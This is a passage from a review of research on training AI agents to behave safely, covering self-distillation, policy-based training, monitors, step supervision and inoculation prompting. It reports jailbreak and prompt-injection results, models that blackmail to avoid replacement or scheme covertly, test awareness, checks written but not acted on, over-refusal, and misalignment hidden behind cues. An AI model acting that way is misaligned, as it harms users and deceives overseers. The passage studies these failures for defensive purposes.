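|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 65.9 | 19.0 | 15.4 | 1.7 | 14.8 | 6.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 49.2 | 13.8 | 3.9 | 0.2 | 4.6 | 11.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.3 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 8.1 | 6.2 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 73.3 | 42.0 | 32.3 | 0.7 | 13.9 | 6.3 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 54.8 | 10.0 | 8.8 | 0.3 | 8.0 | 4.1 |

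OPSA usually does better than ThinkSafe on both measures, but both methods make the models refuse far more harmless requests than they did originally. On one of the two benchmarks, Qwen3-1.7B refused 21% of harmless requests after OPSA. OPSA also scored about 3 points higher than ThinkSafe on tests of mathematics, science and programming.

Fu and colleagues trace the advantage to the first few words of an answer. The teacher and student disagree most within the first ten tokens, where the model either begins with "Sure" or starts to refuse. OPSA concentrates its corrections there because tokens on which the two agree add almost nothing to the loss. Models trained with OPSA also resist attacks that write the opening of a harmful answer for them, and none of these attacks succeeded against Qwen3-1.7B or Qwen3-8B.

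OPSA did worse than ThinkSafe in three of the five models against PAIR, an attack that keeps rewriting its request based on the model's answers. A model can also have weak spots even when attacks rarely succeed on average. Jailbreak prompts written by people succeeded against Qwen3-8B in only 0.7% of attempts, but at least one of those prompts worked for 62% of the forbidden requests.

An agent's dangerous choice may come after its first ten tokens. The disk-cleaning agent might spend twenty harmless turns measuring folders before it writes a delete command. Self-distillation would still correct the tokens in that command, but the reasons OPSA works in chat may not apply to agents.

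### Starting from a written policy

*PolicyAlign* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a policy document, with no examples of good answers. A strong language model reads the policy and writes requests that would violate it. The student answers these requests without the policy, and a teacher that has the policy scores each token of each answer.

Some of the invented requests are useless because the model already handles them safely. Wu and colleagues therefore have the student answer each request with and without the policy in its prompt, then compare the probabilities the student assigns to the two answers when the policy is absent. For example, if the geometric average token probability is 0.8 for the answer written without the policy and 0.2 for the answer written with it, the request scores ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39. They train the student on the highest-scoring requests. Qwen2.5-7B trained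 this way resisted 88% of jailbreaks on one benchmark and 84% on another, compared with 74% and 72% when it was trained on the same number of randomly chosen requests.

In PolicyAlign, Wu and colleagues also tested the original models with the policy in their prompts, so retention can be calculated. The figures are the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over four benchmarks.

| Model | Original, no policy | Original with policy | PolicyAlign, no policy | Retention |
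|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 19.3 | 8.2 | 4.7 | 1.31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.5 | 19.3 | 7.0 | 2.01 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 23.9 | 7.5 | 3.0 | 1.27 |

The PolicyAlign models also refused fewer harmless requests than the original models did with the policy in their prompts. They answered 89% to 90% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, while the original models answered 69% to 85% with the policy and 92% to 96% without it.

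A student can outperform the original model, even when that model has the policy in its prompt, because the teacher also improves during training. The teacher's weights slowly follow the student's. Training also gives the student practice on many violations, which a prompt can't provide.

Ordinary fine-tuning on safe answers also worked better than putting the policy in the prompt, lowering attack success to between 3.7% and 8.0%, so self-distillation isn't essential for that improvement. But the fine-tuned models refused more often, answering only 73% to 82% of the harmless requests. The comparison with self-distillation changes both the training method and the model that wrote the answers. Wu and colleagues also report no results for the trained models with the policy put back in the prompt, so we can't tell whether it would provide further protection.

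Harmfulness scores fell in law, finance and medicine when each field had its own policy. On one legal benchmark, the average fell from 3.9 to 2.1 on a scale of 1 to 5. Every test was a single text request.

### When the teacher's advice comes too late

A teacher scoring the student's answer has to work from what the student has already written. If the student is several hundred tokens into instructions for a crime, even a teacher that sees the rules may continue the instructions. *EOPSA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured this by having the student write the first t tokens and the teacher finish the answer. The Teacher Rescue Rate is the share of these answers that end safely. Early in training, it fell steeply as t grew, so the teacher's corrections were no longer reliable late in an answer.

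EOPSA limits the student's answers to the longest of three lengths at which the teacher still rescues at least 75% of them. During Qwen3-1.7B's training, the limit began at 128 tokens and rose to 1,024 after 50 steps, once the student's openings had become safer. The trained model resisted 86.1% of harmful requests, compared with 80.3% after training with a fixed limit of 32 tokens, 85.1% with 512 and 82.8% with 1,024. Supervising the later parts of long answers therefore seems to do some harm, but chance could account for part of these small differences.

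Training on far fewer tokens produced a larger gain. About 8% of tokens carried 80% of the divergence, and 71% of those had nothing to do with safety. The refusal prompt had mostly changed the teacher's style. EOPSA trains only on tokens where the teacher turns towards caution, such as where the student would write "The" and the teacher would write "Wait". This raised the share of harmful requests resisted from 86.1% to 91.2%, using about seven tokens per answer compared with OPSA's 800 or so.

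| Model | Harmful requests resisted: original | OPSA | EOPSA | Harmless requests refused: original | OPSA | EOPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 54.4 | 88.7 | 91.2 | 0.2 | 10.6 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 71.4 | 96.7 | 98.1 | 1.2 | 6.4 | 6.2 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 45.2 | 93.4 | 96.1 | 1.4 | 12.6 | 14.6 |

Late advice is probably a bigger problem for agents. Once the disk-cleaning agent has deleted the only copy of a folder, a teacher with the checklist can improve how the agent reports the mistake but can't recover the files. Harness-Zero's reviewer avoided this by correcting each response before it took effect. For the same reason, a developer using self-distillation might end each practice run at the first bad deletion. Methods that supervise individual steps can also address the problem.

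### Safer answers that help less

Rules can also make the teacher itself too cautious. In *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-4B, which reads both images and text, using a teacher given a set of safety principles. Compared with the original model, the trained model scored 64.5% for safety and 25.0% for helpfulness, where 50% means the two are equally good. When asked how circuses train elephants, the original model explained the methods and called them abusive, while the trained model refused and offered to suggest resources on elephant welfare.

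The student's answers shared few words with the principles, so it wasn't copying phrases from them. Wen and colleagues found that the teacher's answers became shorter and more alike once it had the principles, and they argue that the reverse divergence exaggerated this change. Adding some forward divergence kept helpfulness at 45.9% but cut safety to 50.8%, which removed nearly all of the benefit. Their remedy is to first fine-tune the teacher on a mixture of rule-guided and fuller answers, which they report gave better safety and helpfulness than the other methods they tried.

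This result should make us cautious about the refusal figures for OPSA, PolicyAlign and EOPSA. In one of Wen and colleagues' tests, the trained model complied with slightly more safe requests than the original (96.6% against 95.0%), but its helpfulness halved on another. Refusal rates don't show whether a model's answers have become worse.

None of the main tests of these four methods involved an agent using tools. The disk-cleaning agent could become similarly overcautious, perhaps asking permission to delete every temporary file until its owner turned the checks off.

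### Agents under temptation

OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, tested deliberative alignment on agents in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They trained models on rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking an instruction or deliberately doing badly on a test. In 26 kinds of test unlike the training tasks, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. The standard tests left the rules out of the prompt, and the models cited them from memory in their reasoning. But the models sometimes recognised that they were being tested, which made covert actions rarer. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when a model believes it is not being tested.

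Anthropic had a related problem with its Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional scenarios to avoid being replaced. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute this largely to the models' safety training having consisted almost entirely of chat without tools. Such training had worked for chatbots but did not carry over to agents.

Researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of examples and tested it as an agent with opportunities to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table gives the average rate of misconduct.

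| Training examples | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None added | | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, safe actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, safe actions with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same kind, in a larger set | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The agent resisted the temptation in every example of the 30-million-token sets, but the sets differed in the prompts Claude had when writing the responses. To get more ethical reasoning, Kutasov and colleagues added instructions to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and removed them before training. The best version told Claude to oppose deception, argue openly against unjust rules and leave final decisions to humans. This is context distillation applied to an agent, and it worked much better than copying safe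 actions alone. Repeating some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 examples per set gave similar results, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference.

Claude was given the added instructions when it wrote the training examples. In the tests, the system prompt instead gave the agent a strong goal, such as serving American interests, that conflicted with its replacement. Kutasov and colleagues don't report the original model's misconduct rate with the best instructions in its test prompt, which would be needed to calculate retention.

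In the advice examples, a user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives an opinion. For example, an engineer might want to let software bypass human approval during cyberattacks. Claude drafted a reply, then rewrote it while looking at the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should think and behave. Without the rewriting step, the misconduct rate was 19%, so the quality of the replies mattered far more than the topic.

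The training prompts weren't completely free of guidance. The system prompt in one published example, which Kutasov and colleagues chose at random, still includes a request for "appropriate human oversight of critical decisions". The 28-fold reduction in data is also based only on the finished examples, not the text Claude produced while drafting and revising them.

The model trained on the advice examples also did best overall on a broader automated assessment, whereas training on dilemmas like those in the test had little effect outside the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. A developer who trains her agent on staged disks and tests it on similar ones could likewise be misled by good test results.

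Making chat training look more like agent work also helped. Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to harmful chat requests, though the tools didn't help to answer them. In reinforcement learning, misconduct in the agent tests fell somewhat faster with these requests than with plain chat requests.

### Learning the reasons from documents

A model can also learn about its rules before it sees any examples of good behaviour. In model spec midtraining, developers first train it on documents, such as invented articles, that discuss the rules and the reasons for them, and then fine-tune it on conversations. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) taught one model that certain cheeses were good because they were affordable, and another that the same cheeses were good because they were American. They then fine-tuned both models on identical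 conversations about cheese. The first model came to prefer affordable art and transport, while the second took more pro-American political positions.

In the safety test, the model played an email agent that discovers it may be replaced and can do harm to prevent that. The fine-tuning examples were single-turn conversations without such tasks. One comparison group learned to imitate both reasoning and answers, as in the first stage of deliberative alignment. The figures are rates of misconduct.

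| Model | Original | Deliberative-alignment style | Documents, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

The documents added 41 million training tokens, so the two methods didn't get the same amount of training. With up to 80,000 fine-tuning examples on Qwen3-32B, the deliberative-alignment style matched the method that used the documents, and both brought misconduct close to zero. The documents help most when good examples are scarce, as they would be for a new safety checklist.

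Training on these chat examples carried over to agents, although Claude 4's ordinary chat training had not. This is most likely because the examples came with principles that also covered the agent's situation, such as why an AI shouldn't harm people to preserve itself.

Li and colleagues also compared three versions of the same five rules. One gave the rules alone, another explained them, and the third added more detailed rules to match the length of the explained version. Models trained on the rules alone sometimes reinterpreted a safety policy to justify a harmful action. With Qwen2.5-32B, this happened in 20% of cases with the rules alone, 12% with the extra rules and 2% with the explanations. A disk-cleaning agent could similarly misuse the rule "confirm that a backup exists" by making a copy on the same failing disk and then deleting the original. If it has learned that the backup is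 there so that the user can recover her files, it has a reason not to do this.

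## Does supervising each step make safe behaviour last?

Process supervision scores each step of a run, while outcome supervision scores only the result. With process supervision, a developer can reward a safety check even when the result would have been the same without it. In a small test on simulated household robots, a model trained on single decisions acted more safely than one trained by comparing whole runs, even without the critic that had guided its training. Most other methods keep a safety prompt, an output format or a separate checker at run time, so it isn't known whether the behaviour they produce would last without these.

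### A careless run with a good result

Suppose the disk-cleaning agent makes four attempts at the same task and looks for a backup of "old_builds" in only two. The backup exists, so all four attempts free the space and lose nothing. An outcome reward gives each attempt a score of 1, so each has an advantage of zero. If the reward also favours short runs, the two attempts that skipped the check score higher.

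Process supervision could instead subtract 1 for each unchecked deletion. The scores are then 1, 1, 0 and 0, which gives the careful attempts an advantage of +1 and the careless ones −1. If training applies the penalty only to the delete command, it does not penalise the agent's harmless earlier steps.

Researchers first compared the two kinds of feedback in mathematics. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues found that a model trained only on final answers solved about as many school word problems as one trained on individual steps, but more often reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues reported that a grader trained on individual steps was better at picking out correct solutions to competition problems than one trained on final answers.

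Training on outcomes alone can teach models some of the skill of finding faulty steps. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models earned a reward only for their final verdict on a piece of work, yet they became better at locating its first mistake. They improved by 2.5 to 5.4 points on recorded agent runs, generally less than in mathematics. The paper attributes the difference to the fact that an agent may fail because of an action it never took, which leaves no faulty step to find. Skipping a backup check is one such failure.

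Step feedback also has a different purpose in safety than in mathematics. In mathematics, it should lead to the same correct answers that outcome feedback rewards. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) proves that it does so only if the step rewards, added up over the rest of the run, are always higher for the action with the best expected result than for any worse action. Simple rewards for single steps can break this condition. A developer who rewards short runs but wants the agent to do the backup check has to break it on purpose, by making the bonus for checking larger than the reward for the time saved.

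### Writing the check into the run

One way to supervise a safety check is to give it its own section in the agent's output. Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning When to Act or Refuse* with a framework called MOSAIC. On each turn, the agent writes a plan, may add a safety check in a marked block, and then calls a tool, answers or refuses. The agent refuses by calling a tool that ends the run and records a reason. A prompt sets out this format and describes the check as optional.

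MOSAIC separates the steps but scores each run as a whole. The model attempts each training task four times, and GPT-4o compares every pair of complete runs and picks the safer and more appropriate one. A win is worth 1 point and a tie 0.5. In a published example, a user asked for a summary of research on sound therapy. The run that found and read a research file scored 2.5 points, a refusal scored 2, and two answers from memory scored 1 and 0.5. The refusal came second even though GPT-4o was instructed that an agent shouldn't refuse harmless tasks. After adjustments for format and length, training applies one score to the whole run, without identifying which step earned it.

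The table compares three models before and after training. Direct injections are malicious instructions planted in the user's prompt.

| Model | Harmful tasks refused | Direct injections followed | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74% → 87% | 55% → 42% | 90% → 84% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 86% → 89% | 46% → 29% | 44% → 85% |
| Phi-4 | 94% → 88% | 19% → 28% | 78% → 91% |

Training made Qwen2.5 more cautious and made Phi-4, which had often refused, more willing to act. The prompt, the optional check block and the refusal tool stayed in place at test time. The untrained models also wrote some safety checks, so they apparently worked under the same prompt. The table therefore shows what training adds to the scaffold, but not how much safe behaviour would remain without it.

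The scaffold alone has a large effect. When Agarwal and colleagues added the prompt and refusal tool to GPT-4o and GPT-5 without any training, refusals of harmful tasks rose from zero to over 90%. The plain agents may have scored zero partly because they had no refusal tool, but GPT-4o's average harm score also fell, from 0.31 to 0.07. With the scaffold, the two models refused 19% and 24% of harmless tasks.

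In a further experiment, a separate copy of Qwen2.5-7B was trained without the check block. It refused 59% of harmful tasks, compared with 87% for the full method, and followed direct injections more often (49% against 42%). However, it followed injections hidden in tool results less often (24% against 33%) and completed more harmless tasks (94% against 84%). The paper's text says that leaving out the check made both kinds of attack more successful, but its table shows that hidden injections became less successful. The check block seems to have made the model more likely to refuse, but not safer against every attack.

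### Which decision gets the credit?

*STEPSAFE* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) also scores single decisions, but it trains a monitor rather than the agent. Before each action takes effect, the monitor reads the task, the history and the proposed action, then lets the agent continue, asks for clarification or stops the agent. For every harmful run in the training data, annotations mark when the risk first becomes visible, when the agent breaks a rule, and the last step at which stopping still prevents the harm. The right decision depends on the stage the run has reached, as these scores from *STEPSAFE* show.

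| Stage | Continue | Ask | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No visible risk yet | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Risk visible, no rule broken yet | −1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| Last chance to prevent the harm | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Suppose the disk-cleaning agent has found no backup and starts writing a deletion script. Training samples three responses from the monitor: one asks (score 1), one stops the agent (0.5), and one lets it continue (−1). A response's advantage is its own score minus the average of the other two, so asking gets 1 − (−0.25) = 1.25, stopping gets 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, and continuing gets −1 − 0.75 = −1.75. The monitor judges the same action after the same history in all three responses, so a mistake it makes later can't reduce the credit for a good decision here.

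To test this idea, Gu and colleagues trained four copies of Qwen3-4B that differed only in how training assigned credit. The last column is the percentage of harmful runs the monitor flagged plus the percentage of safe runs it did not flag, minus 100.

| Credit assigned to | Harmful runs not stopped in time | Safe runs left alone | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole run | 31.5% | 73.4% | 39.6 |
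| Each step, compared with all steps in the task | 34.8% | 74.3% | 34.8 |
| Steps that share a state, including later rewards | 38.3% | 79.7% | 38.8 |
| Each step, compared after the same history | 26.4% | 70.1% | 41.2 |

Simply scoring every step did worse than scoring the whole run. Gu and colleagues attribute this to routine steps, which outnumber the dangerous ones and dominate the training. Comparing responses after the same history caught more harmful runs than any other method, but it also interrupted more safe ones. Its lead over whole-run scoring was only 1.6 points.

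The complete method first trains the monitor on examples, then adds self-distillation from a teacher that is given annotations the monitor lacks at test time. The trained 4-billion-parameter monitor failed to stop 27.6% of harmful runs in time, compared with 33.3% for the untrained model, and left 80.0% of safe runs alone, compared with 64.1%. The monitor learned to work without the annotations, but because the agent itself learned nothing, removing the monitor would remove the whole benefit.

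Li, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *RubricEM*, did train the acting agent, though the skill they studied was writing research reports. Their agent works in four marked stages: plan, research, review and answer. A judge scores each stage from 0 to 1, and a stage's return is its own score plus part of the scores of later stages. If the review scores 0.2, the answer scores 0.9, and the review gets 80% of the answer's score, the review's return is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.92. A careful review that scored 0.9, followed by the same answer, would get 1.62. If only the answer were rewarded, both reviews would get 0.9.

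Li and colleagues measured how much the stages help by fine-tuning two copies of Qwen3-8B on demonstrations by the same teacher. One copy learned from demonstrations divided into stages, and the other from demonstrations that followed an ordinary loop of reasoning and acting. The staged copy did better, and 600 training steps of reinforcement learning improved it further, while the other copy's gains were small and unstable. Both copies were rewarded only for their answers, so the advantage came from the structure of the demonstrations and not from feedback on each step. In another comparison, which started from the staged copy, rewarding each stage worked better than rewarding only the answer over the same number of training steps.

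With the full method, the average score on four benchmarks rose from 33.9 to 49.2 after training on demonstrations, then to 55.5 after 1,400 steps of reinforcement learning. The second gain also includes the effect of training the model to write useful reflections on its past attempts. In the main tests, the agent had no stored reflections to draw on but still used its four stages. Li and colleagues did not compare it with a trained agent that had to work without those stages.

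### Advice that stays at run time

A separate checker can also advise the agent instead of just stopping it. In *ToolSafe*, by Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026), a guard model reads each proposed tool call and explains any danger, and the agent then reconsiders. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-14B when tool outputs contained malicious instructions.

| Setup | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed |
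|---|---|---|
| No guard | 86.5% | 52.3% |
| Guard ends the run | 6.5% | 50.0% |
| Guard gives only a safety rating | 26.0% | 52.5% |
| Guard explains its judgement | 7.0% | 58.1% |

The explanations help, since almost four times as many attacks succeed when the guard gives only a rating. But the agent's weights never change, so without the guard the attack success rate would return to 86.5%. Mou and colleagues note that agents sometimes don't fully follow the advice, and they propose training the agent and guard together. A developer could also train the agent on its corrected actions, with the advice that prompted them deleted.

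### Training with a critic, acting without one

*SafeBranch* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to simulated household robots. When a robot breaks a safety rule, GPT-4o identifies the step responsible and writes a short piece of advice. The simulator returns to that step, and the robot's model chooses again, this time with the advice. The two choices form a training pair with the advice deleted, and the model learns to prefer the safer one. A filter discards corrections that depend on facts found only in the advice, because the robot couldn't know those facts on its own.

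One task was to move a peach from the fridge to a dirty plate, wiping the plate first and closing the fridge. A model trained to imitate safe runs wiped the plate but then kept placing the peach. A model trained to prefer whole runs that were safe over ones that were unsafe skipped the wiping. The model trained on single decisions wiped the plate, closed the fridge and finished.

The figures below are percentages of tasks, and no critic was present in any of the tests.

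| Training | Completed | Completed safely | Completed safely with new target objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6 | 3.1 | 4.8 |
| Imitating safe runs | 59.4 | 21.9 | 43.4 |
| Comparing whole runs | 65.6 | 0.0 | 7.5 |
| Comparing single decisions | 59.4 | 28.1 | 46.9 |

This is direct evidence that safer behaviour learned from step feedback can stay in the weights after the critic is removed. Training on single decisions did far better than training on comparisons of whole runs, perhaps because two runs differ in many ways unrelated to safety. Its lead over plain imitation is much less certain. The scores in the first two columns are consistent with a test of 32 tasks, which would mean nine safe completions against seven.

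A stronger test of whether step supervision transfers better would give the step-trained and outcome-trained agents equal amounts of data, then remove the same scaffold from both. Lee and colleagues come closest because they used the same model and benchmark for each method, but their outcome training compared whole runs, which is only one form of outcome training. Their main results also leave out the untrained robot with the critic's advice, so we can't calculate retention. Gu and colleagues compared forms of credit more cleanly, but only for a monitor. None of these studies ran the full test on a language-model agent that works with files and commands.

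A habit also has to survive later training. In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model that answers questions about images was rewarded first for using tools and then only for correct answers. It kept making about three to five tool calls per question, while a model rewarded only for correct answers from the start stayed near one. The habit probably lasted because the tools still helped the model answer correctly. A backup check doesn't help an agent complete its task in this way, and ordinary reinforcement learning weakened a similar checking habit in the Harness-S experiments. A developer would be wise to keep the penalty for unchecked deletions in every later round of training.

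### Checks written but not acted on

An agent rewarded for writing safety checks may learn to write them without acting on them. *SaFeR-ToolKit* (2026), a method for models that read images, rewards correctly formatted safety traces and penalises those with fewer than three entries. It also scores the trace's quality and the answer's safety, which limits the problem, but some of the reward is still for the writing itself. MOSAIC's judge reads the agent's safety checks as well as its actions, so a persuasive check might give a run a higher score than it deserves. Agents already make forbidden tool calls and then refuse in words, and training that rewards the words could make this more common.

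The amount of written checking is a poor measure of safety. Before MOSAIC training, Qwen3-4B wrote an average of 88 tokens of safety checks per turn on harmful tasks. Afterwards it used the check block on only 0.1% of turns, yet it refused slightly more harmful tasks. The penalty for long turns may have led the model to drop the checks, and it may have moved its safety reasoning into its plans. A developer could test whether a check determines what an agent does by editing the check. For example, if the agent has written "a backup exists" before deleting a folder, the developer could change this to "no backup exists" and let the run continue. If the agent still deletes the folder, it isn't relying on the check.

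The best reply to the objection is that training can score actions as well as words. *DeepTool* (2026), which concerns skill, compares each action with an expert's and leaves the model free to reason in its own way. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) scores the order of tool calls. Under its reward, a risky tool is acceptable after the agent has made a real attempt with ordinary ones, and the penalty is largest when the agent has tried nothing else first. A program could likewise score the disk-cleaning agent by finding unchecked deletions in its command log, and what the agent wrote about safety would not affect the score.

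An agent can also take a required action without using the result. In the image study, rewarding every tool call produced many redundant ones, while rewarding only calls that helped with the answer made the model tend to avoid using tools. The disk-cleaning agent could likewise search the backup drive, find nothing and delete the folder anyway. The reward therefore has to depend on whether the agent acts on what it found, deleting the folder only if there is a copy and asking the user if there isn't. This works only if some backups on the practice disks are missing, since otherwise an agent that ignores its search results still earns the full reward.

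## Why can trained behaviour stay tied to the training context?

If every training example contains the same prompt, a model can fit the examples by showing the trained behaviour only when that prompt is present. Researchers have repeatedly found this conditional behaviour in chat models trained on harmful advice, insecure code or unusual writing styles. An agent always trained with a checklist in its context may likewise be careful mainly when the checklist is there. The evidence for this is indirect, because very few of the experiments involved agents or safety rules.

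### Two ways to fit the same runs

Suppose the chance that the disk-cleaning agent checks for a backup is 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where the score s is

s = b + w × c

Here c is 1 when the checklist is in the prompt and 0 when it isn't, b is the agent's general tendency to check, and w is how much the checklist adds to that tendency. In the invented figures used earlier, the untrained agent made a bad deletion in 30% of runs without the checklist and 5% with it. If the agent checked in every run without a bad deletion, b is about 0.85 and w is about 2.10.

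The developer trains the agent on careful runs, with the checklist in every prompt, until it checks 99% of the time, which requires a score of about 4.60. These runs determine only the sum of b and w, so any split between them fits equally well. If training raises both by the same amount, b ends at about 1.67, and the agent checks only 84% of the time once the checklist is removed. If the developer deletes the checklist from the training prompts, training has to raise b alone, and the agent checks 99% of the time without the checklist.

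The checklist also weakens the training signal. In this model, each careful example changes the score in proportion to 1 minus the probability that the agent already gave to checking. This difference starts at 0.05 with the checklist in view and 0.30 without it, so a checklist that works well leaves training little to correct. A real language model may divide the credit quite differently, but if all its training runs contain the same text, they can't determine the division either.

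### Keeping or deleting the checklist

When developers train on scaffolded runs, they can keep the scaffold's text in the training input or remove it. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) kept reminders to use no more authority than a task needs. Context distillation instead generates behaviour with the text, then removes the text before training. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) does this with system prompts for medical and safety tasks. On-policy self-distillation also trains the student without the text, since only the teacher sees the rules.

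Whether the student sees the prompt during training changes what counts as a good checklist. Fu and colleagues found some evidence that prompts with a stronger effect on the teacher produce safer students. But if the student also sees the prompt during training, a strong effect may be a disadvantage, because the prompt already accounts for the good behaviour.

### A prompt that stops a trait from spreading

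Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) used this effect in *Inoculation Prompting*. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics questions, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. With ordinary training, the model learned both habits. They then added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and left it out of the test. The model now answered in English, though still often in capitals.

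In another experiment, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. After ordinary training, the model answered in Spanish about 60% of the time. When only the Spanish examples included an instruction to speak Spanish, the trained model reliably answered in French.

Inoculation can also limit emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Tan and colleagues added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples, and the model gave far fewer harmful answers when tested without that sentence.

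The researchers think the prompt makes the trait less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. Two results support this. When a model was trained on insecure code, prompts that described the bad behaviour worked as inoculation, but a meaningless string and a similar prompt without the description did not. In another experiment, prompts that relied on an association, such as "Alice" writing in capitals or "Bob" in Spanish, worked only after the model had been taught that association.

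The same explanation could apply to good traits. A prompt that asks for safe conduct makes safe conduct unsurprising, so training could tie that conduct to the prompt instead of making it the agent's default. Tan and colleagues did not test this. If it happens, the training is likely to be wasted rather than to make the agent more reckless, because inoculation tends to leave a trait near its original level. The disk-cleaning agent would behave well throughout training but, without the checklist, would make bad deletions in about 30% of runs, as it did originally.

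### Wanted traits disappear too

The most direct evidence comes from Riché and Warncke's *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (2026). They call a trait conditionalised to a pattern if, after fine-tuning, the trait is substantially stronger under prompts with that pattern than under diverse prompts without it. They repeated and extended seven earlier inoculation experiments, each with a wanted and an unwanted trait. Some training prompts asked for the unwanted trait, some were irrelevant (such as a fact about Venus), and some rephrased the inoculation prompt.

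In the first experiment, trait distillation, Riché and Warncke prompted a model for answers with both a wanted and an unwanted trait, then fine-tuned on those answers with a different prompt. In one version, the wanted trait was French, the unwanted trait was capital letters, and the training prompt asked only for capitals. When they tested the model without any added prompt, the French had almost entirely disappeared along with the capitals. A fixed prompt can therefore tie a behaviour to the training context even if it never mentions that behaviour, and replacing the generation prompt with another fixed prompt during training does not avoid the problem.

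The table gives Riché and Warncke's own ratings of how strongly each effect appeared.

| Experiment | Irrelevant prompts weaken traits | Fixed inoculation prompt weakens both traits | Rephrasing restores some of the wanted trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait distillation | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Spanish and capitals | No | Strong | Strong |
| Bad medical advice | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Insecure code | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
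| Cheating on set tasks | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Programming problems | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Persuasive replies | Moderate | Moderate | Inconclusive |

Each data point comes from a single training run, and the models were fairly weak. "Wanted" is also a loose label for the trait in several rows. In the medical experiment, for example, the wanted trait is the bad advice itself, and the unwanted trait is the wider harmfulness that follows from it. When Riché and Warncke added citing sources as a separate wanted trait in two of the experiments, the fixed prompt did not weaken it. They suggest that the harmful trait may have been suppressing citations, which would hide the prompt's effect.

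The researchers don't think conditionalisation, a general tie between trained behaviour and the training prompt, explains all of inoculation's effect. They believe that where inoculation works well, it mainly affects the trait it names, but they couldn't determine how much of the remaining effect comes from the general tie. A developer who wants to keep a trait would be concerned about that tie.

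Deleting the checklist leaves many other cues in place. Riché and Warncke note that even the markers separating a system prompt from the user's message can act as a cue, so a model trained with varied system prompts may behave differently when there is no system prompt. An agent's runs also share tool names, file layouts and the format of command results.

### Models that look safe until a cue appears

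Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, showed that ordinary tests can miss a trait that is tied to a cue. They fine-tuned models on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% helpful chat, then asked them ordinary questions unrelated to code. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate was 22.3% when a system prompt asked it to format the answer as a piece of Python text. For GPT-4.1, the rate rose from no more than about 2% to 31.2%.

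The cues can be hard to guess. In one experiment, the training data included answers that matched Hitler's biography, and the inoculation prompt was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The trained models rarely gave their name as Hitler without a system prompt, but nearly always did with the original prompt. Some models also did so when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters". *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports a similar result with an invented word as the cue, where negating the prompt often still brought out the bad behaviour, even though training had used varied phrasings around the word.

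Tests that resemble training can make a safety habit look more general than it is, as they did for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Dubiński and colleagues cite another example, from MacDiarmid and colleagues, who studied models that had learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. After further safety training on chat-like prompts, the models no longer showed the resulting misalignment in chat tests, but up to 70% of it remained in tests on agent tasks.

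What makes one prompt a stronger cue than another? Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, compared wording with the model's hidden state, the list of numbers that represents the input inside the network. They took the hidden state just before the model began its answer and scored each test prompt t by

similarity(t) = average over questions q of cos(h(q, t), μ)

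Here h(q, t) is the hidden state for question q under prompt t, and μ is the average hidden state across the inoculated training examples. The cosine is 1 when two states point in the same direction. Kwon and colleagues ranked the prompts by this score and by how much of the suppressed behaviour each brought back, then compared the two rankings. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the rankings were identical.

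| Behaviour and model | Hidden-state similarity | Text similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
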